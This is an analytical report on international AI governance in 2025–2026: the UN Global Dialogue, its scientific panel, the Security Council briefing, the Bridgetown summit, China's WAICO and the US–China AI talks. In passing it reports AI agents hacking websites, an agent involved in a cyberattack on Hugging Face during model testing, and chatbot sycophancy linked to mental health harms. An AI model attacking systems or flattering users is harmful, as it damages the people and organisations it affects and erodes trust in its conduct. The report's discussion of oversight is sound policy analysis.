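The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, more than twice as many as endorsed the Delhi declaration. Its work on AI began ten years before the Bletchley summit, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports it, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg. In 2013 a UN human rights expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Diplomats began discussing them in Geneva the next year. The Human Rights Council began passing resolutions on AI in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced ethical principles for AI in 2021.

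António Guterres, the Secretary-General since 2017, tried to bring these separate conversations together. He set up expert panels and created the post of technology envoy. One group of advisers proposed an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and an AI office inside the United Nations. They also considered whether the world needed an international AI agency. Governments have so far agreed to the panel and the dialogue.

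### Two bodies with different lifespans

In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. A year later, Guterres called it the first universal agreement on AI governance in a speech that the United Nations published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

Dwan helped negotiate the Compact and remembers a fair amount of resistance to the subject of AI safety. Some developing countries asked whether others were using "safety" to keep them away from a powerful technology, and she compared their suspicion to that surrounding the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They had some reason to worry, since, for example, limits on open-weight models could reduce their access.

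The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325 in 2025. The Dialogue brings together governments, and companies, scientists and civil society groups also attend. Guterres gave it the aims of making AI systems safe and trustworthy, helping countries' rules work together and encouraging open innovation. The Panel's 40 experts assess the evidence and write an annual report, which they present at the Dialogue's annual meeting (UN News, 2025).

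The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue may meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel will probably still be writing reports after the Dialogue that was supposed to discuss them has ended.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The UN invited all its members to the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The count of 163 national delegations is more precise than the statement in the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) that all 193 members sat at the same table.

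Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a copy of the UN's own news report. That would leave only 52 with any experience, yet at least 57 of those present had signed the Delhi declaration on AI five months earlier, since 87 countries signed it and only about 30 UN members stayed away from Geneva. He probably meant smaller forums such as the G7 and the OECD. Most governments do not belong to these forums, where international rules on AI often begin.

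The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Neither ranking is a poll of the public. People who write to the UN about AI governance are probably more worried about AI than most, and most governments represent countries without a frontier developer.

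Capacity-building and safety also overlap. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A country without such a team will struggle to contain an attack by an AI agent, whoever built the agent. But capacity-building also includes data centres and computer courses that do not make any model safer, so a government can put it first and spend nothing on safety.

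The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. This was low-level representation for the country with the most frontier developers. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Before the session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that governments work towards a roadmap with a common framework for testing frontier models. The framework would have included shared risk categories and rules on what developers should disclose. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, instead published a non-binding summary of the discussion.

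Costa Rica suggested a smaller goal, "minimal viable interoperability", according to a United Nations transcript. Before the 2027 session, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Each country could keep its own laws, but its regulators could understand test results from other countries. Guterres proposed something very similar in Barbados four months later.

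Brookings held a private discussion of the results on 23 July. Several participants were moderately positive, and more than one thought the Dialogue had given developing countries' governments their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would happen next.

That month, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. It has about 44 members, including heads of state and government, the chiefs of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting on 8 July, the commission made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That aim is worthwhile but has little to do with the risks from the models that some of its members'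 companies build.

### The scientific panel's first report

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN issued an open call for candidates and chose members from all five of its regions. The panel published a preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue.

The UN panel has a wider subject than that report. Besides the risks of AI, its members assess the benefits and the effects on the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and children. According to Tanner and colleagues, their findings include the following:

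- The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- The capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling them lag behind.
- There are documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.
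- Poorer countries are at a disadvantage because they have little influence over how AI develops, and better access to the finished products would not solve this.

The panel also warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reported. The Paris and Delhi texts contain no such warning.

According to the panel, policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend any policy, because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

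The same compromise has helped the International AI Safety Report survive, and it makes sense for a body that answers to 193 governments. It works best if someone else is responsible for turning the findings into proposals. At the UN, that is the job of the Dialogue, which has one session left.

Within days, on 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues questioned the panel's independence in a Tech Policy Press critique titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. Declining to make recommendations cannot by itself remove such doubts, because a panel can also show bias in its choice of evidence. Bengio does recommend policies when he speaks for himself, as he did at the Security Council in September, and governments that dislike those policies may find it hard to separate his advocacy from his role as co-chair.

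Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report had identified many of the same risks, including biological weapons and disruption to jobs. Some of that agreement must come from the evidence. But Bengio leads both groups, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

### AI executives at the Security Council

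On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member, although the United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto them.

Four people from outside government briefed the meeting: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes their proposals.

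| Speaker | Reporting incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements that every country can support, common tests, and ways for states to verify commitments |
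| Delangue | Companies would have to share full records of what their agents did | More open-source tools, so that a few companies and countries do not control AI |

All four wanted better information about incidents. Delangue had the most direct reason, because an AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on his company in July. According to a participant in the Brookings discussion, the attack came from OpenAI's testing of unreleased models. Outsiders could reconstruct such an attack from a full record of the agent's steps, without relying on the developer's account. Companies would resist a duty to share these records more than a duty to report incidents, since the records might also reveal how their products work.

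Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement. Governments could probably accept it, because most of them gain nothing from such weapons and all of them fear terrorists who might use them. But an international convention has banned the weapons themselves since the 1970s. A ban on this use of AI would add little unless states could check that developers were preventing it, so its value depends on his proposal for verification.

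His common tests for loss of control would be harder to agree on. If a model failed them, the developer's home state might have to give up part of its lead, so states would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

Altman said companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that they can keep it aligned, monitored and safe. OpenAI had made a similar promise in Seoul, under commitments that let each company judge its own evidence. In Xinhua's account, Altman did not explain who would judge the evidence under his proposal.

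Vance's warning in Paris about rules that favour big companies applies to the two chief executives. Delangue also had an interest, since his company benefits from open-source AI, and he warned the Council against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. Still, the heads of two leading developers asked governments for more scrutiny than any summit declaration has included.

Xinhua reported no decision by the Council. On the same day, Guterres warned that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

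### The Bridgetown summit, November 2026

At the General Assembly that September, 135 leaders mentioned AI in their speeches, up from three in 2017. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that this concern, and incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites, were the background to a special summit on AI safety. Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted it in Bridgetown on 23 November as a UN event separate from the summit series.

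Barbados was chosen partly because it has no frontier AI company. Gill said the countries most exposed to a global problem should help decide what to do about it. He also argued that discussions of AI safety focus too much on a few laboratories in the United States and China, because AI can cause harm anywhere people use it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

The UN expected about 150 participants, but more than 250 took part, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, and the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported. The UN had announced that ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts would attend. In September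 Norway and Finland had called for control of frontier AI, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call.

French President Emmanuel Macron spoke by video about his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed by then.

### What Guterres proposed

The organisers had not planned a negotiated agreement. At the end of the summit, the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and suggested that neighbouring countries could share pools of AI chips.

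Guterres's main request was for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he worded in two ways on the same day. At the closing press conference he asked member states to "begin discussions" on it. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quoted him calling on them to develop it "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight. Governments could meet the first request with a single meeting, but the second would require a finished framework by November 2027.

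The framework would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation of advanced models; and help for countries that cannot afford to do this alone. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build compatible national systems.

A hypothetical case that came up at the summit, in which an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, shows how this might help. With a shared definition of a serious incident, the bank would know to report the hack, and the government could describe it in terms other countries understand. Those countries could check whether the same agent had attacked their own banks and repeat the relevant tests on the model behind it. If Barbados had its own testers, it would not have to trust the developer's explanation. Each step is useful even if only some countries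 take part, and none requires a government to slow its own companies down.

The "independent and credible oversight" is much harder. Someone has to appoint the overseers, get them access to unreleased models and decide what happens when a model fails. Developers or their governments would have to agree to that access, since a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation cannot compel them. In June, President Trump signed an order that creates a voluntary scheme giving the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. His administration seems unlikely to give international overseers more power than it claims for itself.

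Mottley wanted protection that would not depend on such an agreement. In her conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of buying the product.

A government could use the switch if an AI system inside its own hospitals or ministries started behaving dangerously. The switch would not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against Barbados. With fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados also has little power to set terms for a company such as OpenAI. Macron's suggestion to make companies accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market would be more effective, but only if large markets adopted it together.

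### Money, Washington and Beijing

The practical part of the UN's work has moved faster than the talks. By November, its AI capacity-building network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026). Guterres has also proposed a global fund, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung noted that the hosts' final text named no donors. The sum is small compared with the private investment that Macron announced before the Paris summit, so a shortage of money is hardly the problem.

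China supports this part of the work. It was among the countries that had nominated centres for the network by July, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. But nominating a centre doesn't restrict any Chinese company, so it gives little indication of whether Beijing would accept independent oversight.

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either the United States or China had committed to the framework. The newspaper also cited an article in which Dwan and Gill pointed out that neither country had backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety, although both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Gill helped to organise the Bridgetown summit and had good reason to present its prospects favourably, which makes the admission more credible. The two governments have had only a few days to respond, so their silence is not yet a refusal.

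### Is universal membership worth the delay?

Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. In the same conversation, he said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped to handle the shift of power from states to a few companies. Both points seem right.

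The worst precedent is the talks on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have held in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, they extended the talks only until 2028. Military technology is a particularly difficult subject, and the organisers in Bridgetown kept it off the agenda, but the General Assembly's timetable for civilian AI is also slow. The first two sessions of the Dialogue are ten months apart. If the panel's estimate is right and the trend continues, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks will grow roughly three- to sixfold in that time.

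Whether this matters depends on what the UN is trying to do. Universal membership is mostly a burden when the goal is restraint at the frontier, for the same reason that Velasco and colleagues want a small frontier track. But it helps with incident reporting, because an AI agent can attack a bank in any country, and each state that joins gives the others another source of warnings. Common terms and tests also become more useful as more governments adopt them. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

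Including all states could also help in the longer term, because developing countries are more likely to accept safety rules that they helped to write. Dwan sees a growing consensus on discussing safety and risk management, only two years after developing countries were questioning the subject. If the United States and China ever agree on limits, they will need other countries to adopt them too. The UN could prepare for that even while the two are not ready to agree.

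Gill called Bridgetown a starting point and listed opportunities to take the ideas further in 2027: the second Dialogue in May, the Geneva AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The May session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, and that review would be a natural occasion to extend the Dialogue's mandate.

Guterres's term as Secretary-General finishes at the end of December 2026, and nearly all of the year he gave governments to develop the framework falls after that, so he will not be in office to argue for it. Dwan expects AI to be one of Guterres's defining legacies at the UN, which suggests how much of this work has depended on him. Guterres said he would advise his successor to make AI a priority, but in late November the UN had not selected one, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.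 The Security Council recommends the candidate, so the United States and China can each block anyone whose plans they strongly dislike.

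## China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Dialogue ended in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States did not sign. China proposed the organisation and will host it. The agreement is a treaty, so WAICO is due to have formal members, a permanent headquarters and its own staff, all of which the summit series lacks.

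### From principles to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, identifies two of these principles as the groundwork for WAICO. The first is that each state should decide for itself how to use AI. The second is that governments should develop AI as a global public good under the UN, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind.

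On safety, the Initiative also calls for testing based on how risky a system is and for AI that stays under human control. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a principle clearly aimed at the United States, which was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. He was opening the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that combines an industry exhibition with talks on governance. The government published a 13-point action plan the same day. Much of it concerns computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and the use of AI in industry, but one point proposes a system for testing AI risks, shared information about threats and emergency arrangements. Guterres asked for some of these measures in Barbados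 sixteen months later.

Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the new organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi then took the proposal to the 2025 leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. The Americans skipped that meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note, so nobody of comparable power was there to offer an alternative. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations for the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

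### What the agreement creates

WAICO will have a Council, which makes decisions and may create working groups, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. Any state may join. The Council may also admit non-members and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the United States could in principle follow the work without joining.

Neither SESEC nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions a voting rule or a budget. If each member has one vote, the others could outvote China, but under a consensus rule China could block any decision. If China pays for most of the Secretariat, it will have a large say under either rule.

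Eight more countries signed at the end of July. SESEC lists the 37 as follows, with Russia under Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
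| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that these countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. But recent figures put their share of the population nearer 40%, and China alone has more than two fifths of those people.

The organisation has three priorities:

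- **Capacity-building:** members will exchange policies, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI.
- **Matching supply and demand:** members will use WAICO to find technology and industrial partners, and to build open-source projects together.
- **Support for the UN:** members will help to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

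The organisation's broader aims include mitigating risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but safety is not one of its listed priorities. SESEC's account mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous system. Ma's guidelines are not listed either, although he had described them as WAICO's first task. The Council could still set up a working group to write them.

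Signing a treaty of this kind usually does not bind a state until it also ratifies the treaty domestically. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and the *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) published the decision the same day. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement by decree. The Russian business site Klerk (Клерк.ру) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet.

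### Which summit texts China signed

China endorsed the main declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. It sent officials to Seoul but signed neither of the government texts there. Its record is therefore no worse than that of the United States, which also did not sign at one summit, in Paris.

China's absence from the two Seoul texts needs explaining, because it had accepted the word "catastrophic" only six months before. The Seoul Declaration is easier to explain because its ten national signatories were the United States and its allies or close partners, so the hosts may not have expected China to join. The ministers' statement is harder to explain this way, since its 27 national signatories came from a much wider group. Its plan for shared thresholds also made it the most specific text on severe risk that any of the summits has produced.

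Beijing may be willing to describe the dangers in general terms but not to help other governments decide where to set limits. The texts it signed in Paris and Delhi fit this explanation, since they are mostly about access and require almost nothing on safety. Beijing may instead have objected to the setting, in which Britain, South Korea and the United States were building a network of safety institutes without China. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. No later host has asked governments to sign anything as specific, so China has not had to make that choice again at a summit.

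### Xi's speech and his offers to developing countries

Xi himself opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. He called WAICO a major step by China to respond to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and promised to help developing countries build up their AI. He warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance.

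He did not name the United States, but much of the speech was about American policy. He cautioned governments against stretching national security to cover AI, according to *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times. He also criticised limits on the export of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Both complaints serve China's interests and appeal to governments that share the suspicion of "safety" that Dwan encountered when she negotiated the Global Digital Compact.

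China made further offers through groups it already belonged to. At a summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. A ministry in Addis Ababa, for example, could then run a model on the platform's computers without a contract with an American company. As chair of APEC in 2026, China held two weeks of digital meetings in July, which brought together ministers and included a forum run by the Chinese internet regulator and workshops on teaching the public about AI. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance.

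These offers are more practical than anything in the Delhi declaration. But to plan around them, a country would need to know how much computing power it would get, for how long and on what terms, and the accounts of the speeches give no amounts.

Developing countries have not all sided exclusively with China. India hosted the BRICS summit but has not signed the WAICO agreement, and it had already joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It joined the latter in late June, three weeks before President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev came to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. It makes sense for a country of Kazakhstan's size to get chips from the American-led alliance and models from China.

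### Why China gives its models away

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, and the government treats this as part of its diplomacy. According to China Daily, an official said in June 2026 that China "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts American companies that try to build the most advanced models with a Chinese strategy of getting cheap, open models adopted worldwide.

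A health ministry that rents a closed model sends its questions to the developer's servers, pays for each one and loses the service if the developer or its government cuts it off. With an open-weight model, the ministry can download the weights once, and its engineers can run the model on local machines, train it further on a local language and keep using it regardless of relations between Washington and Beijing. In Delhi, Mensch asked for this control over the off switch. The ministry still needs chips and electricity to run the model.

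China gains from the arrangement too. A company that is short of advanced chips can't easily serve millions of foreign users from its own data centres, but it can let them run its models on their own hardware. Engineers who learn on a Chinese model are likely to build their tools around it and buy related products later. Open models are also popular in rich countries. American companies have started to use Chinese models, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete.

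Open models are harder to keep safe because the developer loses control of them on the day of release. Suppose testers discover in March that a model published in January gives real help with making a pathogen. The developer of a closed model can block those answers for everyone within hours, while the developer of an open one can publish a safer version but the dangerous one stays in circulation. Such mistakes become more serious as open models improve.

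This does not make open release wrong in general. Outsiders can study an open model without permission, which helps a country such as Barbados that wants its own testers, and most models are not capable enough for the worst misuse to be a concern. The sensible policy is to decide before release whether each model is too dangerous to publish. Chinese scientists know the problem well, and Yi Zeng raised it at Bletchley Park.

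In his July speech, Xi urged countries to seize the opportunities of open-source AI. His case for it abroad would be stronger if China also explained which models its companies should not release openly.

### Frontier risk inside China

Under rules from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public in China a generative AI service that can influence opinion. Companies comply in practice, and the internet regulator has registered hundreds of services. The United States only asks developers for early access to certain models, and developers may refuse.

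But the Chinese assessment mainly covers what a chatbot may say. The 2024 technical standard that companies use for it lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The Daily Jagran also describes the Chinese system as one of censorship and strict rules on content and algorithms. A model could pass such an assessment and still help an expert design a pathogen. The 2023 rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect foreigners who download the weights.

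Chinese authorities have so far relied more on guidance than on law to address the most severe AI risks. A national standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second version, published a year later, covers the risks that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of AI.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. Its researchers can clearly test for frontier risks,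 but they have no power to make a company delay a model that fails.

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. This network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai laboratory and Tsinghua University, mainly represents China in discussions abroad. Britain's institute, by contrast, has its own testers and agreements with companies. A foreign government that wanted to compare test results would therefore have several Chinese bodies to talk to, each with a slightly different role.

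The companies have shown little public evidence of their safety work, despite their domestic commitments of December 2024. They have not published the safety frameworks called for in the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute gave them poor grades. The institute relied largely on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a company that reports privately to its regulator. Other governments cannot see those private reports either, so that possibility won't reassure them.

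### Does China lead on AI safety?

The case for Chinese leadership starts with attendance in Shanghai. Xi spoke in person, Tokayev and Guterres attended, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. By contrast, the United States had sent a White House adviser to the UN Dialogue ten days earlier, and President Trump said at the APEC summit in November that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

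WAICO will also exist between meetings, through a Council and a Secretariat backed by a treaty. This is a real advantage over the UN's Dialogue and the summit series, which are not assured of that continuity. Xinhua's description of WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental AI organisation is hard to accept without qualification, because the Global Partnership on AI, to which SESEC compares it, dates from 2020. The Partnership does, however, have close ties to the OECD and no founding treaty of its own.

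Some American experts think the United States has made this easy for China. *Who should regulate global AI?*, Ruwitch's report for NPR, quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who called the launch a "propaganda win" at a time when Washington had left a void. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University worried that another country would write the standards for evaluating AI if the United States did not. She had some reason to worry, because in the same month a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative in Geneva for organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing resources. Shared tests would be good for safety whoever organised them, as long as outsiders could check how they worked.

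The membership is much less impressive as a basis for governing frontier AI. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had joined WAICO by the end of July. Of the 16 members that Velasco and colleagues proposed for their frontier track, only China had joined. No member of the G7 or the EU was among the 37. Agreements between China and these partners would not restrain American developers. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will shape common standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

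Few leaders signed the agreement themselves. The signatories whom the Chinese foreign ministry named were three deputy prime ministers, an Indonesian minister and a deputy chief of staff from the Kremlin. Of the eight countries that joined at the end of July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, five sent ambassadors and Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The signatories' rank suggests that joining was an easy gesture of goodwill for some of these governments, though an ambassador's signature is as legally valid as a president's.

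China's response to proposals for slowing AI development also counts against it, though less than it first appears. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. China's foreign ministry replied within days that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. But Amodei had also argued that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. China would have rejected that part whatever it thought about the dangers of AI, so its reply is poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer of equal restraint.

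Chinese leaders might not see even an equal offer as equal. In the simple game between states A and B, the two start level, but China has far less computing power than the United States, which would keep its lead if both sides stopped today. Chinese leaders may therefore want something in return for restraint, such as access to chips, but American leaders regard the chip controls as the source of their advantage.

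China is leading on access to AI, in Young's entrepreneurial sense and to some extent in the structural one, because it has something to offer other countries. This is valuable, and the Western countries that complain about WAICO have offered developing countries less that they can control themselves. Preventing catastrophe is a different task, in which the main burden on a leader in Kindleberger's sense is withholding a model that could be released. Neither the WAICO agreement, as SESEC describes it, nor China's rules on generative AI require developers to withhold models that are too dangerous.

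The Council could begin to change this with few resources by having a working group write the guidelines that Ma promised in 2025. The hardest chapter would cover when a developer should not publish a model's weights, and China would have to write it even though such guidance would conflict with its own export strategy.

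## The talks between the United States and China

The United States is not in WAICO, so limits on both American and Chinese companies would have to come from the two governments. They have talked about AI on and off since 2024.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California the previous November. The delegations published no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

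The presidents got a little further in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz, treats this agreement as the forerunner of what Donald Trump and Xi discussed two years later. It was easy to accept, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. A state might still be tempted to automate the decision if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a response. Neither government offered inspections, and outsiders could hardly confirm that a person makes the final decision. But the White House did include the sentence in its written account of the meeting, so later officials know what wording it said had been agreed.

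### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump, who had returned to office in January 2025, visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. During the visit Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would start talking about AI and draw up a protocol on good practice to keep the most capable models from non-state groups. The Greek news site insider.gr reported that the governments had signed this protocol, but it quoted Bessent as saying only that they would create one.

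Both governments have an interest in keeping such models from criminals, though China would have to give up more to do so because of its open-weight strategy. Bessent added that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and doubted that they would be the same if China had a big lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that China should catch up before agreeing to much.

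On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York to discuss AI, tariffs and critical minerals. Afterwards Bessent announced a US–China dialogue on AI and said the two countries should notify each other of incidents affecting national security, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the AI discussion had not included American export controls.

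Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, outside those consultations. The ministry named He and Bessent as the leads, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Both men are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and they meet often. But AI is now on the same agenda as soybeans and tariffs, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

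Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' accounts agree in substance that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

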